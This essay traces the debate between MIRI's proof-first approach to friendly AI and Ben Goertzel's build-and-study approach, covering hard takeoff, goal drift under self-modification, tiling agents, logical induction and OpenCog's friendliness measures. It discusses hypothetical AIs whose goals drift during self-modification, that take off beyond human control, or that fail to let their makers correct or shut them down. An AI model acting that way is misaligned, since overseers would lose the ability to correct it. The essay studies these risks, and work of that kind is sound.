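# Provably Friendly AI and Parallel Development of AGI and Safety: How Both Positions Fared After Deep Learning

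## What the Singularity Institute and Ben Goertzel disagreed about before deep learning

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. In the 2000s and early 2010s, a small group of researchers and writers, many of them outside universities, argued over how anyone could build it without disaster. The Singularity Institute was a nonprofit centered on the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It took the proof-first position that nobody should build AGI until someone had a design that could be shown mathematically, from accepted assumptions, to be friendly to humanity. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician and AI entrepreneur, took the parallel-development position that people should develop AGI and its safety together, by building early systems and studying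 how they behave.

Neither side built AGI. The most capable general systems of the 2020s are large language models, which companies built using deep learning, a technique neither side had based its plans on. The dispute still matters because AI companies and governments now face a version of it. They must judge whether training and testing can make a powerful AI safe, and whether development should stop until there is a better way to do so.

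### Two parties with a shared history

According to MIRI's own history (MIRI, 2024), Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then examined that assumption and gave it up. His 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* says he rejected his own 1997 designs in late 2002. By about 2003 the institute had turned to what it called the Friendly AI problem: how to make a superhuman AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as the AI changes itself.

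Goertzel knew Yudkowsky through these years. In 2000 he was running Webmind, a New York company that was openly trying to build AGI. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a polemic against Yudkowsky written a quarter of a century later, Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky came to the office to persuade the staff to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. He says Yudkowsky also showed him Flare, a programming language he was developing to build AGI himself. Writing from the time is friendlier. *Creating Friendly AI* quotes Goertzel praising the work as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, and Yudkowsky wrote a chapter for the 2005 collection with which Goertzel popularized the term AGI. Goertzel later told Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director, that the collection's working title had been "Real AI" and that Shane Legg, later a co-founder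 of the AI company DeepMind, had suggested the final one.

In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company Novamente provided seed money for OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI as a cognitive architecture, a designed arrangement of separate components for memory, reasoning, learning and attention. According to *The Open Cognition Project*, a page of OpenCog project news, the institute paid for one full-time engineer and one part-time developer from January of that year. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the institute, but he explained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) that he directed only OpenCog and other people ran the rest of the research. The relationship cooled after the institute's leadership passed from Tyler Emerson to Michael Vassar. After the institute decided OpenCog was outside its focus, Goertzel gave up the title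 but stayed on as an adviser, a role he still held when he published that essay.

### The Scary Idea and its four premises

Goertzel wrote the essay after a dispute in the comments on his blog. He had posted about his AGI project, and readers influenced by the institute replied that they hoped he would fail, because an AGI without a proof of friendliness would kill everyone. He called the belief behind these comments the Scary Idea. It holds that anyone who advances toward AGI without a provably safe design will very probably bring the human race to an involuntary end. Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but he disputed that this outcome was very probable without such a design.

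Goertzel also had to assemble the case for the Scary Idea himself, because he could find no clear statement of it in the institute's publications. The four premises he listed are therefore an opponent's reconstruction, drawn from years of reading and conversation. They form a chain in which someone builds an AGI without a provably friendly design, the AGI improves itself too fast for anyone to intervene, and it ends up with goals that leave no room for people, as the great majority of possible goals do. Goertzel thought the reasoning held if one accepted the premises.

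The argument starts from the claim that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. In 2010 Goertzel found this plausible but thought very broad intelligence might tend to bring empathy with it, though he was no surer of that than of its opposite. Readers of LessWrong, the web forum Yudkowsky started, debated the point in a thread named after Goertzel's essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). One commenter defended Goertzel's reservation by appealing to self-interest, arguing that an AI that wiped out humanity would forfeit an endless series of mutually profitable exchanges. Others answered that trading with a less productive partner is better than ignoring them, but is no longer worthwhile when the stronger party can take the weaker one apart and make something more useful from the material.

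Goertzel came to prefer a different answer, that random minds are irrelevant. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he recalled a 2010 lecture that the institute's Anna Salamon gave to a class he and his father taught at Rutgers University. As he remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said a random mind was unlikely to be friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He proposed a roughly human-like architecture with friendly-looking goals, which people would raise with care and bring into society. This reply counters the argument about random minds, but it doesn't address the possibility that builders aim at friendly goals and narrowly miss.

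That case depends on the fragility of value, the claim that an AI whose values are only slightly wrong would produce an outcome people would find worthless. Goertzel doubted this because human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, which made them look fairly robust to him. But the institute had a somewhat different problem in mind, since values can survive centuries of gradual change in people and still be distorted when a programmer tries to write them down as a goal for a machine. Five years later, in *Superintelligence*, a review article on the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of that name, Goertzel (2015) granted part of this. He discussed Bostrom's example of an AI that has the goal of making people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent smiles, and agreed that a short summary of human values carries its usual meaning only among humans. He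 thought the trouble might be confined to AIs that pursue an explicitly stated goal, and that an AI which absorbed its values from dealing with people might escape it, though such an AI could also learn the wrong lessons.

A hard takeoff is a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI through self-improvement. An AI that is good at AI research improves its own design, and each improved version does the same work faster. The economist Robin Hanson, who was sceptical of the prospect, had debated it at length with Yudkowsky in 2008. Goertzel's view was closer to Yudkowsky's. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but declined to put odds on it, and in 2015 he expected the gap between human-level AI and a transformed world to be well under the sixteen years that the futurist Ray Kurzweil allowed. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about how much warning there would be. He argued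 that a takeoff was very unlikely before some system had plainly shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and that progress up to that level would be fairly gradual. His programme depends on this, because it requires a period in which researchers can examine systems that are not yet dangerous.

The remaining premise is that a hard takeoff will very likely end in an AI with no respect for people's right to exist, unless it starts from a provably friendly design. Goertzel had no strong sense of the probability. He expected it to depend on features of the AGI that researchers would identify by experiment over the coming decades, and he doubted that anyone could produce such a proof for a practical system. By 2015 he and the institute differed little on this point. He tended to agree that a human-level AGI with friendly goals, left free to rewrite itself, would probably end up pursuing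 other goals, and he partly agreed that the new goals would have little to do with human values. He did not accept that humanity would then probably die. He thought such advanced minds might go somewhere else and leave people alone, and that nobody could know. He named nothing that would make them spare anyone, so his optimism here rested on uncertainty about what they would do.

### Goertzel's four-step plan

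Instead of proof, Goertzel proposed proceeding as experimental sciences usually do, in four steps. Researchers would build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and household robots. They would study the ethics and cognition of these systems empirically. They would then try to combine the experimental data with conceptual work into a solid theory of how AGIs think and behave. Finally, humanity would decide collectively what to do next. It might go ahead with a superhuman AI capable of a hard takeoff, pause AGI development because of the risks, or build what he called an AGI Nanny, which would watch over the human race and keep AGI and other technologies from going wrong.

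The pause is in tension with the rest of the essay, where Goertzel predicted that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress. He also argued that delaying AGI would harm people, because AGI could cure diseases that are now killing them. The last step of his plan therefore calls for a kind of collective choice that he thought was out of reach when he wrote. He expected people to know far more by then, but he did not explain how that knowledge would enable them to stop.

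If the institute's premises are right, the plan fails much earlier, because one of the early systems might take off before anyone has finished studying it. Goertzel argued that anyone who accepts those premises should look for a provably safe design and neither build AGI nor publish theory on how to build it. He said this was why the institute was then doing no practical AGI work. He worried more about human malice, fearing that someone might seize early AGIs and use them for mass destruction, or rush from them to a superhuman AI that then did harm on its own.

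### What the two sides agreed on in 2012

Muehlhauser opened the 2012 dialogue by listing points on which he thought he and Goertzel agreed, and Goertzel disputed none of them. According to Muehlhauser's list, AGI was likely within the century and would transform the world whether the takeoff was slow or hard. It could destroy humanity or be the best thing that ever happened to it, and a good outcome would take careful effort. The list also included Goertzel's own view that people were unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily. Goertzel also mostly agreed with Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), the institute's newest statement of its basic case, which argued that human-level AI might well arrive before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI could soon follow, and that the result could be ruinous if nobody controlled it. He complained that they had left out the Scary Idea, which institute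 staff still defended in conversation.

The sharpest disagreement concerned goals. Muehlhauser held that an AI's capability and its final goals vary independently, a view that Bostrom had named the orthogonality thesis. On this view, a machine with the final goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis would be very good at solving it, by whatever means. It would have no reason to drop the goal as stupid, and it would have good reason to protect the goal from change, because a machine with a different goal would stop working on the original one. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel accepted that this might be true in principle but denied that it described the systems people were likely to make. He proposed that intelligence and goals depend on each other in practice. If a highly intelligent system could learn from the world and revise its own aims, he thought it very unlikely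 to settle on filling the universe with images of Mickey Mouse, though he admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this.

Both men acknowledged weaknesses in their cases. Muehlhauser said publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. Goertzel conceded that his faith in OpenCog was also an intuition. He could argue only that a finished OpenCog might plausibly reach human-level intelligence and might turn out benevolent if people raised it properly.

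Goertzel concluded that in a modern democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's project takes either an ironclad argument or a great deal of hysteria. This seems accurate as a description of how projects start and stop, but it doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof when a project may endanger people who never agreed to it.

### The systems that came instead

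General-purpose AI was then built with neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in data as numbers, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic and outputs an answer. To train it, engineers run examples through the network and measure how far each answer is from the right one. They calculate which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and they make those changes. After enough repetitions the network can do the task, although nobody has written rules for doing it and nobody can simply read the network's aims from its weights. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers.

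A large language model is a very large neural network that learns from text. In its initial training, called pre-training, it goes through an enormous quantity of writing and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Grammar, facts, habits of reasoning and a sense of what people approve and disapprove of all help with prediction, so the network picks up a good deal of each. After pre-training, it can continue almost any text plausibly. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, since real documents contain both.

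Post-training turns that system into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers. They also have people, or other models using written principles, compare its answers, and then adjust its weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. For mathematics and programming, they can automatically reward the model when its solution passes a check. The model learns most of what it knows about human values in pre-training, but how far it acts on them depends in large part on post-training, so it can describe a value accurately and still fail to follow it.

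### Four claims that can fail separately

Language models fit neither party's plan, so asking which party was right is not much use. The institute argued that AGI built by ordinary trial and error would very probably be fatal, and its remedy was proof that an AGI would be friendly. It could be right about the danger even if nobody can ever supply the proof, in which case the world is in worse trouble than the institute first supposed. Mathematicians might also learn to prove useful things about AI systems that would have been safe anyway.

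Goertzel wanted to learn about safety by building early systems and watching them, and he combined this method with an architecture called OpenCog, which he described in 2012 as perhaps half implemented. The method could also succeed on systems he had no faith in, and he has since argued something similar. In his 2025 polemic, he maintained that scaled-up language models will not become AGI, but he took the fact that training can influence their behaviour as a hint that AI systems can learn values.

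Even the institute's diagnosis and Goertzel's method are logically compatible, because researchers might learn a great deal from early systems, including that the danger is as bad as the institute feared. Goertzel allowed for that result in 2010, when he included a pause among the options at the end of his plan.

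## The case for proof before building, and what the research produced

The institute's demand for proof looks excessive beside ordinary engineering, where people make aircraft and medicines safe enough by testing them and fixing what goes wrong. Yudkowsky explained the demand on LessWrong in January 2013, in a reply to Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala. In *Evaluating the Feasibility of SI's Plan*, they had objected that the institute was waiting for a perfect theory while other teams, content with rough methods, would get to AGI first. They wanted the institute to work on imperfect safety measures for imperfect systems.

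Yudkowsky replied that he had never sought perfect safety. He was concerned with an AI that becomes superhuman by rewriting its own program, perhaps a billion times. If every rewrite carries a separate chance of corrupting the AI's goals, corruption becomes almost certain by the end, even if each chance is tiny. He wanted a way of rewriting that avoided this separate risk. He thought one might exist because a program on a computer chip behaves predictably enough to reason about exactly.

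### How small risks compound

If an AI modifies itself n times, and each change independently corrupts its goals with probability p, the goals survive all the changes with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a billion and n is a billion, that probability is about 37%. If p is one in a million, the AI should expect a thousand corruptions, and its goals have practically no chance of surviving. To keep the goals intact with 99% probability over a billion changes, p has to be about one in 100 billion. Testing could hardly establish a figure that low, because it would take some 300 billion trials without a failure to be reasonably sure of it.

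The same arithmetic would apply to a person whose brain ran as software and who set out to edit it a billion times using ordinary good judgement. Either mistakes would pile up until the person had different values or stopped functioning, or the person would realize how much confidence each edit requires and make far fewer edits.

Proof would keep the risk from growing with each change the AI makes to itself. Suppose the AI accepts only changes that it has proved will preserve its goals. The proof checker may still have a bug, or the proofs may rest on false assumptions, but these faults would be common to every change. If there is a 10% chance of such a fault, the AI has a 90% chance of keeping its goals, whether it changes itself ten times or a billion times. Yudkowsky could therefore insist on proof without claiming that it would make anything certain.

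Fox and Sotala had compared the two plans by multiplying each one's chance of success by the safety it would give. A 10% chance of finding a theory that gives full safety is worth 0.10. A 40% chance of finding measures that give 40% safety is worth 0.16, so the rougher plan looks better. Yudkowsky rejected the 0.16. He had seen many proposals that he was sure had no chance, though their inventors put the odds at about 40%, and he thought that people who settle for a rough method stop thinking before they discover why it fails. If it fails because of a separate risk at each of a billion steps, the 40% safety falls to about zero, and so does the value of the rougher plan.

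On these numbers, the rough plan is better if its measures give more than 25% safety. Ten changes with a 5% risk each leave the goals intact about 60% of the time, while a billion changes with a one-in-a-million risk each leave almost no chance of that. So the comparison depends on how the AI improves, and Fox and Sotala were not obviously wrong about systems that improve in a few large steps.

Language models have mostly improved through companies training successors, instead of letting the old model edit itself, and 20 successors is a long line. If each has a 1% risk of failure, the whole line avoids failure about 82% of the time. If the risk is one in a million, the danger is negligible. Compounding matters in so short a line only if the risk at each step is high. It may well be, because training shapes each successor's goals anew, and the older model's good behaviour doesn't guarantee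 the newer one's. But then the worry is about training and doesn't depend on the billion steps. The successors' risks also may not be independent, since a flaw in a shared training method could be present in every model from the start.

Counting each adjustment of the weights during training as a self-modification would make n enormous again. But later adjustments can undo earlier ones, and the formula treats every corruption as permanent. Yudkowsky's calculation would apply in full if AI systems began to alter themselves, or design their successors, in long sequences that nobody checked, with each version inheriting the previous one's errors.

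Goertzel has since tried to remove the assumption of permanence. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) looks for conditions under which a system could rewrite itself in ways its earlier versions would not have foreseen and still preserve what matters most. A metagoal is a goal about how the system's other goals may change. The simplest version requires every deliberate change to bring the system closer to its intended goals. *Goals That Grow Back* (Goertzel, 2026) extends the idea to accidental damage and forgetting. It argues that a system holds a value securely if the rest of its memory and habits would regenerate the value after someone deleted its explicit statement.

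On this account, the outcome depends on whether repair between changes outpaces the harm the changes do. Suppose each change moves the system at most one unit away from its goals, and repair then halves the distance. After successive changes the distance is at most 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and it never reaches 2. Goertzel concludes that if repair is too weak, the system can lose its values entirely in a finite number of steps, each of which looks fine on its own. He therefore accepts something like Yudkowsky's conclusion for systems that cannot repair themselves.

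Goertzel's result gives developers something to measure. They can copy a system, damage the copy in controlled ways and record how fast its goals recover. When he wrote the essay, he had worked out the mathematics with the help of AI agents, but the experiments had not yet been done. He also found that a single approved change, if it is too big, can wreck a system that otherwise repairs itself perfectly, so deliberate changes still need a checkpoint. Repair also restores whatever value the system had before, including a bad one.

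### Whether anyone could prove friendliness

Goertzel disputed the Scary Idea and also doubted that anyone could supply the proof the institute wanted. Any such proof rests on assumptions, and his 2010 essay asked whether the overwhelming majority of scientists would have to find them reasonable, or the institute itself. Yudkowsky's argument needs only assumptions that don't bring a new chance of failure at every step, but it leaves open who should judge them.

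Goertzel's most damaging objection was that proving an AI will keep pursuing a goal requires stating the goal precisely, and nobody knew how to do that for "friendliness" or "safety". He thought people understand human values largely through practice, empathy and remembered experience, and much less through explicit statements. He preferred to let an AI absorb values from its dealings with people, a method poorly suited to guarantees. Yudkowsky had proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Goertzel dismissed this as science fiction, though he admitted his own alternative, coherent aggregated volition, was neither neatly formal nor guaranteed to succeed.

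A defender of proof can answer that keeping a goal and choosing one are separate problems. A method for preserving a goal through a billion changes might work for any goal, so researchers can look for it before they know which goal to install. This is a fair defence of the research, and the institute's mathematicians did work in this order, but such a method would not be enough to make an AI friendly. It would also preserve a mistaken goal, and the makers could not then fix the mistake unless they had also made the AI corrigible, meaning that it would let them correct it or shut it down.

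Goertzel also argued that a proof about an AI would rest on current physics, and that physicists have sometimes radically revised their theories. But those revisions have seldom changed what existing machines do. Einstein's work, for example, left clocks and steam engines running much as before. A proof about a program needs only the assumption that the chip computes as its designers intended. The objection is stronger against a proof about the AI's effects on people, which would need a reliable model of everything the AI might affect. Goertzel added that no proof could rule out aliens waiting to eat humanity once it becomes clever enough, but no other plan, including his own, could rule them out either.

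Goertzel also expected that any provable design would need far more computing power than anyone could supply, and he offered his own GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture) as an example. GOLEM is an outer structure that can wrap around various AGI systems and uses a powerful narrow AI to estimate probabilities. In 2010 he described it as horribly inefficient, but closer to a provably friendly AI than anything the institute had made public. His paper *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) gives an informal argument, not a proof, that such a system may be able to preserve its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence. He hoped it would be "probably beneficial" and "almost surely not destructive".

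The point about computing power reflected a suspicion that a highly intelligent system on realistic hardware must be considerably unpredictable. But people can prove things about a program whose behaviour they cannot predict. Nobody can foresee all the moves of a strong chess program, yet if it checks each move against the rules before playing it, its programmer can prove that it never makes an illegal one. Friendliness is harder to prove because nobody has defined harm as exactly as the rules of chess define illegal moves.

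### How an agent could trust its successor

The institute's mathematicians studied how an AI could preserve its goal when building a more capable successor. They wanted the AI to approve a successor only if it could establish that the successor would serve the same goal. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described an obstacle to this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They had refined the work at two of the institute's workshops, the first with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that the pattern, including its goals, repeats like tiles on a floor.

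A hypothetical parent agent acts only when it has proved, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action serves its goal. It is deciding whether to build a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It cannot check each of the successor's future actions in advance, because a successor that predictable would hardly be smarter than its parent. The parent therefore has to trust the successor for general reasons, without knowing what it will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this requirement the Vingean principle.

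The natural argument for trusting a successor fails when the successor shares its parent's axioms. By reading the successor's program, the parent can prove that the successor will act only after proving that the action serves the goal. To conclude that the action will serve the goal, the parent must also prove that anything provable from those axioms is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that it cannot do so without contradicting itself.

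By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. For any statement S, the proof uses a self-referential sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then S is true". Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, because it can verify its own proofs, and combining this with L gives a proof of S. So the system can prove that if L is provable, S is provable too.

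If the system has the trust that the parent needs, it accepts that if S is provable, then S is true. It follows that if L is provable, S is true. This is what L states, so the system has now proved L. Since L is provable, the system concludes that S is true. The argument works for any statement S, so an agent that trusted all its own proofs could prove that 0 equals 1, or that any action is safe.

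The parent can still trust a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But each generation would then need weaker axioms than the last, and eventually one would be too weak to verify a successor. Starting from an infinitely high level doesn't help, because any descent through such levels ends after finitely many steps. An AI meant to become more capable would therefore be able to prove less mathematics after each self-improvement.

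Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways around the obstacle. In one, each agent in an endless series uses a different set of axioms, and agent n trusts the next agent's proofs on the condition that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. An agent can check this condition for any particular number but cannot prove it for all of them, which blocks Löb's argument. The agents no longer grow weaker, but they end up believing that set theory contains a contradiction, which mathematicians have strong reason to think is false.

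The other workaround adds an unknown number, k, to the axioms. The agent may trust its successor while k is greater than zero, and k drops by one with each step of trust. An outside observer can show that k may be arbitrarily large, so the line of successors can be arbitrarily long. It is hard to say what k would mean to the agent, or why a sensible agent would believe in it.

The work shows that the obvious way of building a self-trusting agent fails, but some less obvious ways don't. It is still far from a design for a friendly AI. These agents act only on proof, and a real agent almost never has a proof that an action will turn out well. They also can't learn about the world, and their goal is a formula that somebody has already supplied.

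Researchers have since moved to agents that reason with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to such agents, but he did not show that they would trust their successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) tried to show this using updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to before learning what situation it was in. They considered an agent that chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. If only outward behaviour affects the results, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never has a reason to prefer changing itself.

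Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one computation has no later self to trust. They also proved a version for an agent that decides one action at a time, but only by assuming that its separate decisions already fit together well, an assumption they described as bold and unjustifiable. They presented their results as sketches and wrote that theorems of this kind have a long way to go before they can offer significant practical advice. Twelve years after Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, the mathematicians had avoided the original obstacle but had not reached the kind of trust they wanted.

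### Logical induction

An agent that reasons with probabilities also needs probabilities for mathematical claims, including claims about what a program will do. Ordinary probability theory doesn't supply them. It requires that if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that fact, as it implies every mathematical truth, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A real reasoner who hasn't calculated the digit has no grounds for that certainty.

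At MIRI, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) solved a large part of this problem in *Logical Induction* by treating beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents means the reasoner considers the statement 50% likely. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proven statements, and the reasoner tries to price statements well long before the prover reaches them.

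On this definition, a reasoner's prices are good if no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit them, and such a reasoner is called a logical inductor. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A strategy is efficient if a computer can work out each day's trades in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days, such as its square or cube. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter treatment, gives the same definition and the central theorem, which is that any theorem prover of this kind has a computable way of setting prices that meets the criterion.

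The construction combines an endless list of traders, each held to a budget, into a single trader that would exploit the market if any of them could. Each day the algorithm looks for prices that this combined trader cannot profit from. It raises the price of any share the trader would buy and lowers the price of any share it would sell. Because traders must respond to prices without sudden jumps, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which the adjusting stops. At those prices the trader buys only at a full dollar and sells only at zero, so it cannot make money.

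A computer can find these prices only approximately, but it can limit the combined trader's gain to 50 cents on the first day, 25 on the second, 12.5 on the third, and so on. The total never exceeds a dollar, so neither the combined trader nor any of the traders that make it up can exploit the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved from this one criterion that the inductor has many properties one would want in a reasoner. Its prices must eventually settle, because if a price kept swinging, a trader could profit without limit by buying low and selling high. The prices of a statement and its denial must add up to about a dollar, because a trader could profit by buying both whenever they cost less, even without knowing what the statement means. If nobody can efficiently predict the digits of pi, the inductor learns to give each distant digit about a 10% chance of being a 7.

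The results about self-reference bear most directly on the problem that Löb's theorem had created. One example is a sentence stating that its own price on a given day will be below 80 cents. If the price is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and should cost more; otherwise it is false and should cost less. Over a long series of such sentences, a logical inductor's prices converge to 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can predict whether a price will be above or below it.

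A logical inductor also learns to trust its own later judgement. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later consider a statement more than 95% likely, it already gives the statement at least a 95% chance on that supposition. The proof allows for paradoxical exceptions. An agent that relies only on proof cannot have this general confidence in itself without contradiction. A logical inductor can, because it holds its beliefs as probabilities rather than theorems. It learns to expect that its axioms will produce no contradiction in any proof up to a given length, though it never becomes certain that they are consistent in general.

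This was a substantial theorem about reasoning, but nobody could build a friendly AI from it. The algorithm's inventors called its running time abysmal and wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They could give no computable limit on how long the good behaviour would take to appear. A logical inductor also doesn't select which questions to work on. It doesn't choose actions or have goals, so the result about trusting its own future beliefs doesn't yet show how an AI could trust a successor to keep the same goals.

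Garrabrant and colleagues hoped logical induction would have a less direct benefit. They compared it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, in which an ideal predictor weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. No computer can run that predictor, but practical machine learning often uses its basic method of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones. The researchers hoped engineers would one day relate their own approximations to logical induction in a similar way and so gain firmer guarantees about systems that reason about themselves. That is a reasonable reply to Goertzel's complaint about infeasible designs, since an algorithm can be useful to people who will never run it. Still, the researchers described logical induction as a first step, and the institute's original argument called for a finished design before anyone built AGI.

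### The 2017 programme and what its failure means

By its own account, MIRI had concentrated since 2013 on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. Within a year of the logical induction paper it changed direction, and from 2017 to 2020 it put its main effort into new research directions that relied much more on engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who had worked on logical induction, announced that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He wrote that MIRI was regrouping and searching for plans that might still work.

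Soares was writing about the programme begun in 2017, not conceding that provable friendliness had failed. MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale through 2021 and 2022, with a team that stayed the same size and no effort to expand it. But MIRI, which had made the case for proof, no longer expected its own mathematics to produce a friendly design in time, and in 2023 it prioritized policy and communications over research.

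None of this shows that a proof of friendliness is impossible. To show that, someone would have to state exactly what a friendly design must satisfy and then derive a contradiction, as Löb did for systems that trust all their own proofs. Even an impossibility result might rule out only a general method. Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but programmers still prove that particular programs stop by writing them in a way that makes the proof possible. Likewise, a theorem that nobody can verify the friendliness of an arbitrary mind would leave open whether someone could design a mind so that its friendliness can be verified. Goertzel had no such theorem. He strongly suspected that provable safety was infeasible, based on neuroscience and his own design work.

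There were also few attempts. A reader who commented on MIRI's 2024 account of its history guessed that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to absolute rest. Progress looked impossible to them until Einstein dropped that idea. A field can be stuck because it lacks the right concept, as in this example, but many fields have also been stuck because what they were looking for did not exist.

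The proof-first position, however, requires that someone find a proof before anyone builds AGI, or that everyone wait until one is found. We can infer little from a small team's years of work about what mathematicians might manage in a century, but that work is fair evidence of what such a team could finish before its competitors build AGI. On that point, Fox and Sotala's 2013 warning has held up well.

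## The case for building and studying early systems, and what OpenCog produced

For Goertzel's method to work, early systems also had to become capable enough to have ethics worth studying, and soon enough for people to use what they learned about machine ethics before somebody else built AGI. He thought it was worth trying because he doubted that anyone could give an AI human values without living and working with it.

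### Teaching values by living with an AI

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) described human ethics as drawing on practice, empathy and remembered experience, which they linked to different kinds of memory. An AI given only explicit principles would therefore have trouble applying them. It might store the rule against taking other people's things but be unable to tell whether the rule covers a toy a child has dropped. Goertzel and Pitt wanted teachers to correct such mistakes as they came up, explain the corrections, and save abstract lessons about justice until the AI had some practice in sharing. The teachers would also have to follow their own rules, because the AI would be observing their behavior.

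Goertzel still held this view in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026), a debate with host Liron Shapira on a podcast about AI risk. He compared making an AI compassionate to raising children, which he said was not that hard, since his three adult children had turned out to be pretty nice people. Shapira objected that some of a child's compassion is built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion is built in, and said developers would have to design an AI's motivations to play the same part. That moves much of the difficulty from upbringing back to design. Goertzel and Pitt had described the problem well in 2012, when they wrote that human empathy begins with a baby's physical contact with its parents and the habit of breathing in time with other people, both of which a game character lacks.

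Their own design gave OpenCog explicit top-level goals, more precise than human ones, from which it would work out subgoals. This need not conflict with Goertzel's objection that nobody can state friendliness precisely enough for a proof, because the top-level goals would get their meaning from a network of related concepts that the AI would learn from people. One of the goals would be to understand the others better. Instead of defining kindness, the programmers would have to find out whether the AI had learned what kindness is, and experiments might help with that.

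Goertzel would have preferred a theory, so he had worked on the mathematics of goal stability. He told Shapira that this mathematics became easier as he assumed more computing power, much as a population of evolving programs is easier to analyse if it is infinite. He could prove much less about a machine barely as intelligent as a person. Such a machine can't simulate in any detail how a change to itself would affect the world, and nobody has a formal model of the human world in which to describe those effects. He thought MIRI's mathematicians had the same problem. Theory is therefore weakest for the first AGIs, and Goertzel worries most about the transition from those AGIs to superintelligence. He looked to experiments on weaker systems to make up for the missing theory.

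Goertzel also pointed out that a world without AGI is dangerous. Nuclear weapons already exist, and advanced bioweapons and nanotechnology may follow. If AGI would help humanity survive them, delaying it is also risky. Shapira replied that the size of these dangers matters. If humanity had an 80% chance of catastrophe anyway, even a very risky AI might be worth trying, but at 10% it would make sense to go more slowly. Goertzel said he couldn't give a believable probability, and that having one wouldn't change what he did.

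The argument still has to be quantified. Suppose AGI would remove a 0.2% yearly risk that something else wipes out humanity. Waiting 20 years would then add about four percentage points of risk, so the delay would save lives on balance only if it reduced the risk from AGI itself by more than that. Someone who puts that risk at 10% would have to judge whether 20 years of research could bring it below about 6%. AI may also increase existing dangers. Goertzel's own example was buggy AI-written code in the systems that control a country's weapons, which could kill a great many people without superintelligence.

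### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel and Pitt described nine measures that could make an advanced AGI more likely to be friendly, without guaranteeing it. Most of these were still proposals when the paper was published.

| Measure | What it involves | How far OpenCog had got by 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity for ethics | Equip the AI with every kind of memory that human ethics uses | The design had a place for each kind |
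| Ethical teaching | Give lessons suited to the AI's stage of development | The team intended human players to teach game characters |
| Stable goals | Set explicit top-level goals and let the AI derive the rest | Game characters ran on explicit goals, which the team had not chosen for friendliness |
| Slow self-improvement | Make the AI consult people and other AIs as it changes itself | Proposal |
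| Links to the "Global Brain" | Connect the AI to the internet and to a wide range of people | Proposal |
| Consensus between opposed groups | Help people find shared values for the AI to adopt | Proposal |
| A community of AGIs | Let AIs with similar ethics correct any that go astray | The team had designed a tool for translating between AIs' concepts but not built it |
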